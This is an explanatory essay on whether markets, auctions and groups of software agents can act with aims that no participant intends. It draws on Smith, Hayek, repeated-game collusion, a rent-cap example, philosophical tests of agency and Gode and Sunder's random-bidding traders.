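# System-level agency without individual intention in markets and adaptive software

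## What it means for a system to act when none of its parts intends the result

System-level agency is the capacity of a collection of interacting people, firms or computer programs to adjust its behaviour to keep producing a certain result when circumstances change. Such a collection could be a market, an exchange where programs trade, or a group of software agents that share a task. These collections sometimes produce results that look planned although no participant planned them. For example, rival shops may keep their prices at the same high level without communicating. When a government bans one way of doing business, the trade may continue by another route within months. Economists and philosophers have argued about such cases for some 250 years. The arguments now matter more in practice because software sets prices, trades shares and negotiates with other software.

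Most words for action suggest an actor who wants something, so two terms need defining. An adaptive agent is a person, firm or program that changes what it does in response to results. An intention is a goal that an agent represents and that guides its action. Wanting a result is not enough. A shopkeeper who would love to see the whole high street thrive, but who sets her prices only for her own profit, does not intend a thriving high street, even if she knowingly helps to bring one about. The definition does not require consciousness. A program that stores a sales target and checks its options against it has an intention in this sense, while a program that merely repeats whatever worked well last time may have none.

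An aggregate is a collection of interacting agents considered as one system. The same thing can be an agent in one analysis and an aggregate in another. A supermarket chain, for example, is one seller in the grocery market, but it is also several thousand employees. A strategic outcome is a result that would make sense as a move in pursuit of a goal, whether or not anyone has that goal. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road charge the same high price for a year. That would make sense as a move by a single owner of both stations. But the prices alone don't show whether the two owners struck a deal, each watches the other's sign, or both buy from the same wholesaler.

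### Side effects, as-if objectives and results that hold

When people remark that a market or a crowd "did" something nobody meant, they can have in mind claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a system had a side effect nobody intended. In a full restaurant, people at each table raise their voices to hear each other over their neighbours, who do the same, until everyone is shouting. No diner wanted this, and nothing in the room works to maintain the noise, so if half the tables leave, the room goes quiet and stays quiet.

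An aggregate can also behave as if it maximised something. At a village auction, each bidder wants to buy a clock as cheaply as possible, and the auctioneer wants her commission. Bidding continues until one person remains, so the clock goes to whoever in the room would pay most for it. A planner who wanted only to give that person the clock would have produced the same result. The winner's willingness to pay is then an as-if objective, meaning a quantity that an aggregate's behaviour maximises although no participant is trying to maximise it. But if the keenest buyer's car breaks down on the way, the clock goes to somebody else, and nothing in the auction corrects this.

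When one of a town's six bakeries burns down, queues lengthen at the other five. Those bakeries light their ovens earlier and hire the people who lost their jobs, and a supermarket adds a metre of shelf space for bread. After a few weeks the town eats about as much bread as before, though it is made in different places by different people. System-level agency means that the aggregate changes its behaviour and the result stays the same, which can happen without any baker having the town's bread supply as a goal.

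To find out which claim is true of a given aggregate, somebody has to disturb it, or wait for an accident to do so. As long as conditions hold steady, a quantity that merely happens to sit at its maximum looks just like one that the aggregate would restore. (There are also stricter, formal criteria for calling something an agent, and the bakeries may well fail some of them.)

### The invisible hand and spontaneous order

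Adam Smith used the best-known image of this subject, the invisible hand, in two rather different economic arguments. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes a proud landlord who looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest himself. Because his stomach holds no more than a peasant's, the rest of the crop has to go to the people who cook for him, keep up his palace and supply his trinkets. The rich are thus "led by an invisible hand" to distribute the necessaries of life nearly as an equal division of the land would have done. Smith is claiming that people would eat much the same whether the land belonged to a few lords or to everyone. This stability comes from the fixed size of a stomach, not from anyone adjusting to anything. The argument is also shaky as economics, since a landlord can leave land idle or sell the grain abroad.

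The more famous passage is in *Book IV* of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter on import restrictions. Smith argues that a merchant prefers to invest his capital at home when profits there are equal or nearly equal to those abroad, because he can keep it in sight, knows better whom he is trusting, and knows the law if they cheat him. He then directs it towards whatever produce will be most valuable, because his profit rises and falls with that value. Since a society's annual revenue is the exchangeable value of everything its industry produces in the year, each merchant works to make that revenue as great as he can, while he "intends only his own gain".

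In modern terms, annual revenue in Smith's argument is an as-if objective, and it holds only under certain conditions. Profits at home must be nearly equal to profits abroad. If foreign trade starts to pay much better, capital leaves, and nothing in the mechanism he describes brings it back. And when every merchant makes his own produce as valuable as possible, the total is as large as possible only if one merchant's gain is not another's loss. Smith put the link between private gain and public benefit more strongly earlier in the chapter, where he writes that the study of his own advantage "naturally, or rather necessarily" leads a person to use his capital in the way most advantageous to society.

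A third invisible hand appears in Smith's essay on the history of astronomy. Wight, in *The Treatment of Smith’s Invisible Hand*, notes that it concerns superstition in early systems of belief. Smith is discussing people who attributed thunder and storms to the favour or anger of gods. The hand belongs to an agent they imagined behind events that had none, and making the same mistake is a constant risk in this subject.

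Adam Ferguson, Smith's contemporary, worried about the same mistake in the writing of history. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he argues that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The man who first claimed a field and left it to his heirs did not perceive that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Civil law was only a side effect, since Ferguson doesn't suggest that the early landowners' behaviour was adjusting to bring it about. He also thought that later generations invent designers. Rome and Sparta credited their constitutions to Romulus and Lycurgus, but Ferguson thought it more probable that both governments grew out of the situation of the people, and that the supposed founders merely played a leading part among many who were already inclined the same way. *Ferguson and the Unintended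 Emergence of Social Order* traces the shorter wording now quoted, "the results of human action but not of human design", to this passage. Friedrich Hayek made that wording the title of an essay in 1967.

The economist Hayek did more than anyone to turn the remark into a theory. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981, first published in 1964), he distinguishes an organization, which someone arranges according to a plan, from a spontaneous order, which forms by itself. His simplest example of a spontaneous order is iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet. Each filing responds to the forces acting on it where it lies, and together the filings form a characteristic pattern. An observer can predict the pattern's general shape but not where any one filing will end up. People in a market vary more than filings do, but Hayek thinks an order can still form if their responses are alike in some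 ways, such as most of them preferring a larger income for the same effort. Whoever sets the rules that people follow can influence the general character of the order but has to give up control of the details.

On this account, the market behaves much as the bakeries do. Its participants renew its order every day by responding to events they don't know about directly, in a way that keeps production flowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* entry quotes his 1945 example of tin. If a new use for tin turns up somewhere, or a source of supply disappears, users of tin elsewhere don't know which of these happened and don't need to. They see that tin has become more expensive, and they use it more sparingly.

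Hayek described an aggregate whose adjustments make a result persist, but he denied that it has purposes of its own. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, Hayek (1968) uses the Greek words taxis for a made order and cosmos for a spontaneous one. He states that "a cosmos has no purpose", though people can use it for many purposes, including conflicting ones. He wanted to call the market order a "catallaxy" so that readers would stop picturing it as a household or a firm with a ranking of ends. He objected to that picture because nobody made the market for a purpose, and because the ends people pursue through it do not form a single ranking and nobody knows them all.

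The second reason is a good argument against the idea that a market serves a common goal of its participants. The first, that nobody designed the market, is weaker than it looks, because nobody designed foxes either, and foxes have goals. Hayek likened spontaneous orders to organisms, so the absence of a designer can't by itself rule out that an unplanned system might have something like goals. His wording is also inconsistent. Later in the same paper he writes that competition "aims at" a state in which everything produced is produced at the lowest possible cost. In a footnote he quotes with approval the biologist Garrett Hardin, who read Smith's invisible hand as negative feedback, the principle by which a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. On a charitable reading, "aims" is shorthand for saying that competition works as if lowest cost were its objective.

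### Two sellers and a threat

Smith's adding-up of individual gains fails most clearly when one seller profits by taking customers from another. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or low price at the same time, without talking to each other. The table shows their profits, with the first seller's listed first.

| | Second seller: high | Second seller: low |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller: high** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
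| **First seller: low** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

The first seller earns more by charging the low price whatever the rival does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival charges the high price, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival charges the low price. The same holds for the rival, so both charge the low price and earn 6 when they could have earned 10. Buyers get low prices, though neither seller intended to benefit them.

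Both sellers going low is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Both going high is not, because either seller could gain 2 by undercutting the other. Games with this payoff structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher devised the original game and had a couple of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

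Repetition changes the analysis, though not if both sellers know when the game will end. If it lasts 100 rounds, each seller sets a low price in round 100, as in a single round, because there are no later rounds to protect. Both can see this in advance, so nothing they do in round 99 affects round 100, and they set low prices in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In his textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, Eric Rasmusen points out that this argument can't start without a last round, and gives a simple rule, the Grim Strategy, by which two players can then sustain cooperation. Under this rule, a seller charges the high price until anyone charges the low one, then charges the low price forever.

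Whether the threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later rounds. The discount factor, written $\delta$, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth now, as a number between 0 and 1. A seller who keeps to the high price for ever earns a stream of 10s, worth $10/(1-\delta)$ today. A seller who undercuts earns 12 once and then 6 in every later round. Staying high is at least as good when

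$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 12 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $10 \geq 12 - 6\delta$, so $\delta \geq 1/3$. Undercutting gains 2 now but loses 4 in every later round. At $\delta = 1/2$, staying high is worth 20 and undercutting 18, so the high price holds, but at $\delta = 1/5$ the values are 12.5 and 13.5, and it collapses. The threat of punishment is also believable, because once the rival has gone low for good, a seller earns 6 a round by going low too and only 3 by staying high.

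One third is a low threshold for the discount factor. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller who sets prices once a year has a discount factor of about 0.95, and one who sets them daily has a factor very close to 1. Impatience will therefore rarely stop sellers from keeping prices high. It seems more likely that they can't see each other's prices in time, that there are too many of them, or that they never reach the high price in the first place. They could remain at the low price because charging it in every round is also an equilibrium of the endless game, at any discount factor. The calculation shows that high prices can last once sellers reach them, but not how two sellers who never speak would do so.

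The high price in this example is supra-competitive, meaning higher than independent competition in a single round would produce. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high in this way without any agreement or communication. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines it as the ability of a group of oligopolists (the few sellers in a concentrated market) to coordinate, even without explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. In *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, de Bijl writes that this doesn't require an intention to coordinate, and can arise because businesses observe and respond to one another. He still assumes that competitors understand that they all gain from higher prices. The arithmetic in this example doesn't require even that understanding. It depends on the rules the two sellers follow and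 on their profits, so the result would be the same for two managers who had reasoned their way to the rule and two programs that had found it by chance.

A pair of grim sellers is a poor example of system-level agency, because a single undercut, even an accidental one, ends the high price for good. Sellers who answered an undercut with one round of low prices and then went back up would fit the definition better, since the pair would restore the result after a disturbance. This punishment is milder, a loss of 4 in one later round, so it deters undercutting only when $4\delta \geq 2$, that is, when the discount factor is at least one half. In some simulations, pricing programs that learn by trial and error have come to punish undercutting and then return to high prices in roughly this way.

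## Tests for whether an aggregate is an agent

An aggregate that restores a result after a disturbance has system-level agency in the sense used so far. Many philosophers would require more before calling it an agent, but they disagree about what. Some ask whether attributing goals to it helps predict its behaviour. Others ask what keeps that behaviour going, how the aggregate would respond if its actions had different effects, or whether it forms anything like opinions. The same market can meet some of these criteria and fail others, and a rent cap is a good case for testing them.

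### A cap on rents

Suppose a town has 1,000 flats to let at £900 a month, and at that rent exactly 1,000 households want one. The council caps rents at £600. Another 300 households now want a flat, and the owners of 100 flats turn them into offices, leaving 1,300 households wanting 900 flats. Rent can no longer determine who gets them. Waiting lists partly determine this instead. Landlords stop mending boilers, because somebody will take the flat anyway, and departing tenants ask for "key money", a cash payment for handing over the keys.

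If one household drops out for every extra pound of monthly cost, as these figures imply, then 900 households would still want a flat that cost them £1,000 a month in all. The least keen of those 900 would put up with delay, cold rooms and side payments worth up to £400 a month on top of the rent. The full cost of a flat can therefore end up higher than it was before the cap. (Real caps are messier, since councils exempt some buildings and send inspectors to others.)

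The full cost of a flat tends to rise until only about 900 households will accept it, even though no landlord or tenant is trying to match the number of households to the number of flats. If the council bans key money, departing tenants may instead charge their successors £2,000 for some old curtains, which looks much like resistance to the official enforcing the cap.

If this market has a goal at all, it is to match households with flats rather than to defeat the rent cap. Suppose the council builds 400 flats and lets them at £600. There are now 1,300 flats for 1,300 households, so nobody has a reason to pay for keys. If the market's goal were to defeat the cap, the side payments would continue anyway.

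### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Daniel Dennett's criterion is the most permissive. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a way of predicting what a thing will do. One assumes that it is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to do whatever would best serve those desires. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable in this way. People routinely predict a chess program's moves this way, by asking which move would be best rather than looking at the code.

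An obvious objection to the method is that it would count even a lectern as an agent, because a lectern's behaviour fits perfectly with a desire to stay where it is. Dennett replies that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help people predict anything about it that they couldn't already predict.

Treating the rental market as an agent helps predict its behaviour more than treating a lectern as one does, but only slightly. Someone who assumes the market "wants" to match households to flats will correctly predict that a ban on key money leads to overpriced curtains. But so will someone who assumes only that each household will give up as much as a flat is worth to it. The second person can also estimate the extra cost, up to £400 a month, and predict which households will bear it. Describing the market as having goals is therefore most useful to an observer who has seen the pattern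 but doesn't know the economics.

Dennett also allows for reasons that nobody represents. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do so, since it then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but it does not know this reason. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It helps explain the behaviour because the extra food led natural selection to favour chicks that behaved this way.

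Key money seems to have a similar rationale, since it directs flats to the households that will pay the most for them. But in the cuckoo's case, biologists know of a process that ties the benefit to the behaviour. Without such a process, an observer can make up a rationale for almost anything.

### Benefits that feed back

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), made that process a requirement. He was attacking a habit, common among sociologists and Marxists, of explaining an institution by the good it does for somebody. On his account, a benefit to a group explains a pattern of behaviour only if

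1. the benefit is an effect of the behaviour;
2. it really is good for the group;
3. the people who produce the behaviour do not intend it;
4. the group does not recognise it, or at least does not see what causes it;
5. it keeps the behaviour going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

A side effect can be beneficial, unintended and unnoticed by luck, so it explains the behavior that produces it only if a feedback loop sustains that behavior. In biology, natural selection supplies the loop, because a trait that helps animals breed becomes more common. Elster argues that societies have no general mechanism of this kind, so anyone who claims that a loop exists has to demonstrate it case by case, which he doesn't say is impossible.

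Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, gives an example from economics that seems to qualify. Firms have different procedures for making decisions. Firms whose procedures happen to raise profits survive and grow, so those procedures persist because they are profitable. This could happen even if no manager knew which procedures raised profits.

Key money fails several of Elster's conditions. It isn't clear whom the match between households and flats is good for. *What Functions Explain* argues that a thing can have a function only if some system can be said to have a good, and it is hard to see how life could go well or badly for a rental market. Departing tenants gain from key money, but they know about the gain and intend it. New tenants pay because paying gets them a flat, and they would do so whether or not the totals matched, so the match doesn't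 sustain the payments.

The broken boilers might meet the conditions. Suppose some landlords have always been too disorganised to arrange repairs. Under the cap, tenants take their flats anyway, so these landlords have lower costs than the careful ones and can outbid them when a building comes up for sale. After ten years they own half the town. Neglect has spread because it saves money, although nobody adopted it as a policy and the owners may attribute their success to good judgement. Alternatively, careful landlords may have worked out that repairs no longer paid. The town's property records would help to distinguish the two explanations.

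Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, argues that even a successful explanation of this kind isn't functional. Once a sociologist has shown the feedback, the feedback fully explains the effect, and calling the effect beneficial adds nothing. That seems right for neglected boilers taken on their own. But an observer who knows that the loop works through lower costs can also predict what to expect next, such as dirty stairwells and broken lights.

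Elster's conditions may also be too narrow. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, points out that, oddly, they don't count an explanation as functional if it cites an openly declared function. He describes an intermediate case, where people didn't plan a benefit but later notice it and keep the practice for its sake. Many market practices probably start this way, as when a tenant half-jokingly asks for money, somebody pays, and the neighbours hear about it.

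Pettit defends functional explanation by using it to explain a thing's resilience instead of its history. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts that it never touches. The posts didn't start the ball and don't keep it moving, but they explain why it would stay on course if something knocked it. In another of his examples, golf clubs might have spread only because people enjoy the game, but they also let professionals make useful contacts. If the fees rose sharply, members would think about losing those contacts and stay. The contacts would then explain why golf clubs are resilient, even if they played no part in how the clubs spread.

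This fits the rent cap well. Before the cap, tenants paid only the £900 rent, though many would have paid more if they had to. That willingness had no visible effect until the council capped the rent, and it explains why the cap moved the scarcity elsewhere instead of removing it. However, Pettit's account doesn't support every functional explanation. Some sociologists have explained social inequality by saying it helps fill necessary but unattractive jobs. Pettit notes that if inequality declined, no individual could bring it back, so the explanation works only if a body such as the government would do so. Key money can return without government action, because one departing tenant and one newcomer are enough to revive it.

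### Changing what actions lead to

Computer scientists have turned the idea of disturbing a system into a formal test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or its rule for choosing an action in each situation, if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay as it was if somebody widened the pipe.

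Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

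and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will go right. But a mouse that always turns right out of habit would do the same, so watching it isn't enough.

The experimenter therefore changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse switches, it was going right because of the cheese. The mouse should also switch if the ice is made so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Moving the cheese once, without warning, reveals little about what the mouse wants, because the mouse has no chance to adapt.

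Further interventions separate ends from means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. A mouse that had been making the choice for its consequences should then stop responding to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such interventions correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and which agent each belongs to. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally in every situation.

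The equivalent test in the town is to change what key money achieves. The council could allocate every flat by lottery and check that the winners move in. Paying a departing tenant would then be pointless, and the payments would presumably stop. This would show that the payments respond to their consequences, as an agent's actions should, but not whose goal they serve. To test that, the council could take a vacant flat off the market every time another changed hands for key money. Each payment would still get the payer a flat, but it would make the shortage worse. If the market as a whole were trying to match households with flats, the payments should fall. More likely they would rise, as households competed for fewer flats. In that case the goals belong to the households, and the test identifies hundreds of them as agents but not the market as a whole.

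An investigator who recorded only town-wide totals and never tried removing flats might reach a different answer. Total side payments would change with the way flats are allocated, and the market could look like a single agent whose goal is to house people. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can produce false positives when the stronger assumptions don't hold.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition to ask whether a group of AI agents could have more agency than its members do. A system has what they call functional agency if it uses information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes to maintain or improve its performance. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Its representation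 may capture only correlations, as they think is the case for large language models, or it may model what each action would cause, as in a self-driving car. Humans can also imagine how things would have gone had they acted differently. The definition doesn't specify where the objective comes from, so a system that only pursues goals set by others can still qualify.

The rental market adapts, but it is hard to find anything in it that represents outcomes for the market as a whole. Each household has some idea of what paying key money will get it. The going rate in a district also indicates how scarce flats are there, much as the price of tin does in Hayek's example. But nobody uses these rates to choose a course of action for the town's housing. Key money certainly correlates with scarcity, and someone could argue that correlation is enough for representation, but by that standard a puddle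 also represents the rain.

### Judgements that belong to the group

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a higher standard in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would have them be, and a capacity to act on both. A simple robot that finds fallen cylinders and stands them upright meets all three conditions. A group meets them if it has such states as a group, which can be hard because voting on each question doesn't always produce a usable set of opinions.

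Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. The law requires her to pay if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and she broke it (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Judge 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 3** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". This is the discursive dilemma. If the court votes only on P and on Q and derives the verdict from those votes, the defendant has to pay, although two of the three judges think she shouldn't. If it votes only on the verdict, she doesn't have to pay, although a majority accepts each of the two points that together would make her liable. More generally, List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee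 complete and consistent group judgements whatever the members believe.

They conclude that a group which has to act consistently needs a way to notice and settle such clashes, and that it may end up holding a view most of its members reject. A court or a company can have judgements of its own in this sense. This doesn't require a group mind separate from the members, who usually know that they are taking part in something joint.

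Markets have no such procedure, but they can remove inconsistencies through trading. Suppose people bet on the same case, and tickets that pay £100 if the court finds the named claim true cost £67 for P, £67 for Q and £20 for "P and Q". A trader can sell one ticket on P and one on Q, buy one on "P and Q", and have £114 left. If both claims are found true, she pays out £200 and collects £100. If only one is, she pays out £100. She therefore makes at least £14 whatever the court finds, and traders who notice this will push the prices back into line. In this respect a betting market handles the dilemma better than three judges who vote question by question. But consistent prices provide at most the representations an agent needs. The market has no preference about the defendant, and it doesn't act on its prices, though other people can use them.

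The rental market also fails List and Pettit's test, because it has no view about who should live where and no way of acting on one. A landlords' association with a board that debates the cap, adopts a policy and instructs a lawyer would probably pass.

### Thermostats, evolution and adding up choices

Thermostats have long been a problem for definitions of agency that look only at behaviour. Dennett counted them as a very simple case. Miehling and colleagues exclude them because they can't adapt. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent on its own, but they do count it together with the process that created it. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, but designers who had known about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, for most AI programs trained by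 trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

By the same reasoning, natural selection looks like an agent too, since it would have produced different animals if different traits had helped them breed. One possible reply is to accept this and say that agency comes in grades. For some purposes, only a low grade matters. A council considering whether a ban on key money will work needs to know how people would respond, but it doesn't need to know whether the market has opinions.

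Elster's work suggests a stricter condition, that an agent must be able to wait, which in his sense means passing up a small improvement now to get a bigger one later. In his simplified model of natural selection, a mutation spreads if it helps the first organism that carries it and disappears if it doesn't, so evolution has no general way to wait. People can wait, but the rental market as a whole apparently can't. If the council offered to lift the cap once landlords had kept every flat in perfect repair for two years, each landlord would do better by leaving the expense to the others, as in the two sellers' game, and nothing in the market would make any of them go first. The landlords' association might be able to wait if it could fine its members.

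A different objection is that "the market reacted" only adds up what individuals did. This follows from methodological individualism, the view that social events should be explained by the actions, beliefs and aims of individual people. Elster holds this view, and Mongin traces his individualism to a preference for explaining by intentions, together with the unstated premise that collectives have no intentions of their own. An individualist would say that all that happened in the town was that some tenants paid key money and some landlords neglected their boilers.

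That is correct as a description of events, and a functional explanation needn't deny it. Jackson points out that such explanations can start from the needs of individuals. But a complete list of events can still leave something out. Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Likewise, a list of every side payment in the town would not show that other tenants, with other motives, would have produced much the same going rate.

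Debra Satz and John Ferejohn apply a similar idea to economics in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). They argue that rational-choice theory explains behaviour best where people have little room to choose, because the structure of the situation then largely determines what they do. This is so even though the theory appears to be about individual psychology, since it assumes that people choose the best available means to their ends. Their argument would account for the theory's greater success with firms in competitive markets than with consumers, and with political parties than with voters. A firm that ignores its profits is likely to go out of business whatever its owner is like, but a shopper who ignores bargains only has less to spend.

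In the capped town, a landlord who pays £550 a month on the loan for a flat used to have £350 left for repairs and everything else, and now has £50. Whether she is greedy or kind makes little difference to whether she can replace the boiler. But how large a side payment a tenant will make to live near his mother depends a great deal on the two of them. The structural explanation is therefore strong for the neglect and weaker for the side payments. Where it is strong, we can explain a result without looking into anyone's motives. That doesn't make the market an agent, since a steep hill also slows down every cyclist and is not an agent.

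## How markets behave as if they had aims

### Firms that survive without calculating

A firm that loses money year after year closes, whatever its owner was trying to do. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how much of economics could rest on that fact alone. He objected to the assumption, standard in textbooks of his time, that firms choose the action with the highest profit. Nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain, he argued, because each action then has a range of possible profits. If a new oven would raise a bakery's average profit but also its risk of ruin, it makes no sense to ask whether buying it maximizes profit.

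Alchian explained firms' success by survival rather than calculation, as in Pettit's example of firms whose procedures happen to be profitable. The survivors may be clever or merely lucky. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving. Their drivers look like good planners, though they chose the road at random. If the petrol supply then moves to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, so the traffic shifts although no driver has changed route.

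In this story the aggregate adjusts even though no individual driver does, but only because some drivers who had run out of fuel on the second road were still there. Bankrupt firms don't usually remain in business until conditions improve, so an industry can adjust in this way only if new firms keep appearing and differ from one another.

A rise in wages provides a more ordinary example of the same mechanism. Suppose a town has ten laundries, five with eight workers per machine and five with four. Wages rise, and three of the laundries with larger staffs close because their costs are now too high. The average falls from six workers per machine to about five, yet every owner still in business can truthfully tell a researcher that she has not changed her staffing. Alchian used an argument of this kind against economists who had tried to test the theory of labour demand by questionnaire. He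 wrote that motives and foresight are sufficient for the result but not necessary, and he did not claim that real firms lack them. The argument would apply equally well to firms run by software.

Selection of this kind supplies the feedback that Elster demanded, since low costs keep the lean laundries in business. But Alchian himself warned against treating long survival as proof of merit, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer leads. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years. (The standard formula gives slightly lower figures, nearer 80 and 8.) Those games would have lasted by chance, but a historian who studied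 only the surviving families might credit their methods.

Selection also requires practices to last. If each laundry chose its staffing level at random every year, the laundries that survived one year would be no better prepared for the next. Alchian argued that practices last because firms copy whatever successful firms visibly have in common, such as their usual mark-up or advertising policy. He explained many business customs that look irrational this way. Imitation keeps a good practice going after the founder has gone, but it preserves practices that succeeded by luck just as well.

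A firm only has to do better than its existing rivals. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm with no rivals can keep making poor decisions for a long time. So not every market in which firms can fail behaves as if it aimed at profit. Competition removes the worst of the methods that firms are using, and whether the rest come close to the highest possible profit depends on how many methods have been tried.

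### Traders who bid at random

Some forty years after Alchian imagined his travellers, two researchers built a market of traders who really did act at random. Sunder (2023) describes its origins in *The importance of structural rationality*. After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading, he started a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students, mostly studying business, traded an unnamed good in a small computerised market, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller had a cost for every unit (one seller's first unit cost $34 and the second $46), each buyer had a value, and nobody knew anyone else's figures.

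The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86. The students did not know this, but their prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs' prices started near $100 and also settled in the right range, though they remained more volatile than the students' prices.

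Sunder's students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn, and its only rule was never to propose a trade at a loss. Twelve copies of it captured around 99% of the possible gains from trade, about the same as the students. Sunder and Gode assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it.

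Gode and Sunder published the result in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain (buyers' values minus sellers' costs) divided by the largest gain possible. Ladley (2012) describes the full design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. It covered five patterns of supply and demand and compared human traders, random programs that avoided losses, and random programs that could trade at a loss. The first two groups both came close to 99% efficiency. The third group reached about 90% at most, and its prices did not converge.

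A simpler auction shows why random bids can do so well. Suppose a seller with no costs takes the higher of two bids. One buyer values the item at £100 and the other at £40, and each bids a random amount between zero and that value. The £40 buyer wins one time in five, and each win wastes £60 because the other buyer values the item that much more. The average loss is therefore £12, and the efficiency is 88%. If the second buyer valued the item at £90, he would win 45% of the time, but each win would waste only £10. If he valued it at £10, each win would waste £90, but he would win only 5% of the time. The average loss is £4.50 in both cases. As his value rises, he wins more often but each win wastes less, so the average loss never exceeds £12.50, which occurs when his value is £50. Sunder describes a more general model with an unlimited number of low-value buyers and high-cost sellers, in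 which expected efficiency never falls below about 80%.

If the two buyers instead ignore their values and both bid at random up to £200, each wins half the time, an average of £30 in value is lost, and efficiency drops to 70%. The rule against losses therefore matters a lot, because it makes bids depend on each buyer's private value. Under the rule, a buyer who values an item at £100 can make bids that a £40 buyer cannot.

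### Is it the rules or the traders?

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction "derives largely from its structure". They called the rule against losses a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that this is a mistake, because refusing to trade at a loss is a fact about the trader and a modest form of self-interest. The organisers of a market have good reason to reject a bid if the buyer can't pay it. But they have no reason to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, and no way to do it without questioning her about her tastes and confiscating any extra cash she had brought.

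This criticism seems right to me as a matter of classification—

the rule belongs to the traders and not to the auction—but it doesn't revive the older view that traders must seek the highest profit. Avoiding losses is far easier than maximising gains. Sunder now says openly that he assumes traders have the judgement to avoid losses, and describes this condition as so weak that it is hard to tell from a budget limit.

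Gjerstad and Shachat also object that prices vary much more with the random programs than with people, with a standard deviation of 8.53 compared with 1.70 in a typical trading period. They compare the random programs' market to a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract just after opening, the next pays $371 and a later one $736, and the same happens every day. When they used programs that estimated from past trades how likely each offer was to succeed, the standard deviation fell to 1.74. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten found that even the average price of random traders can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric.

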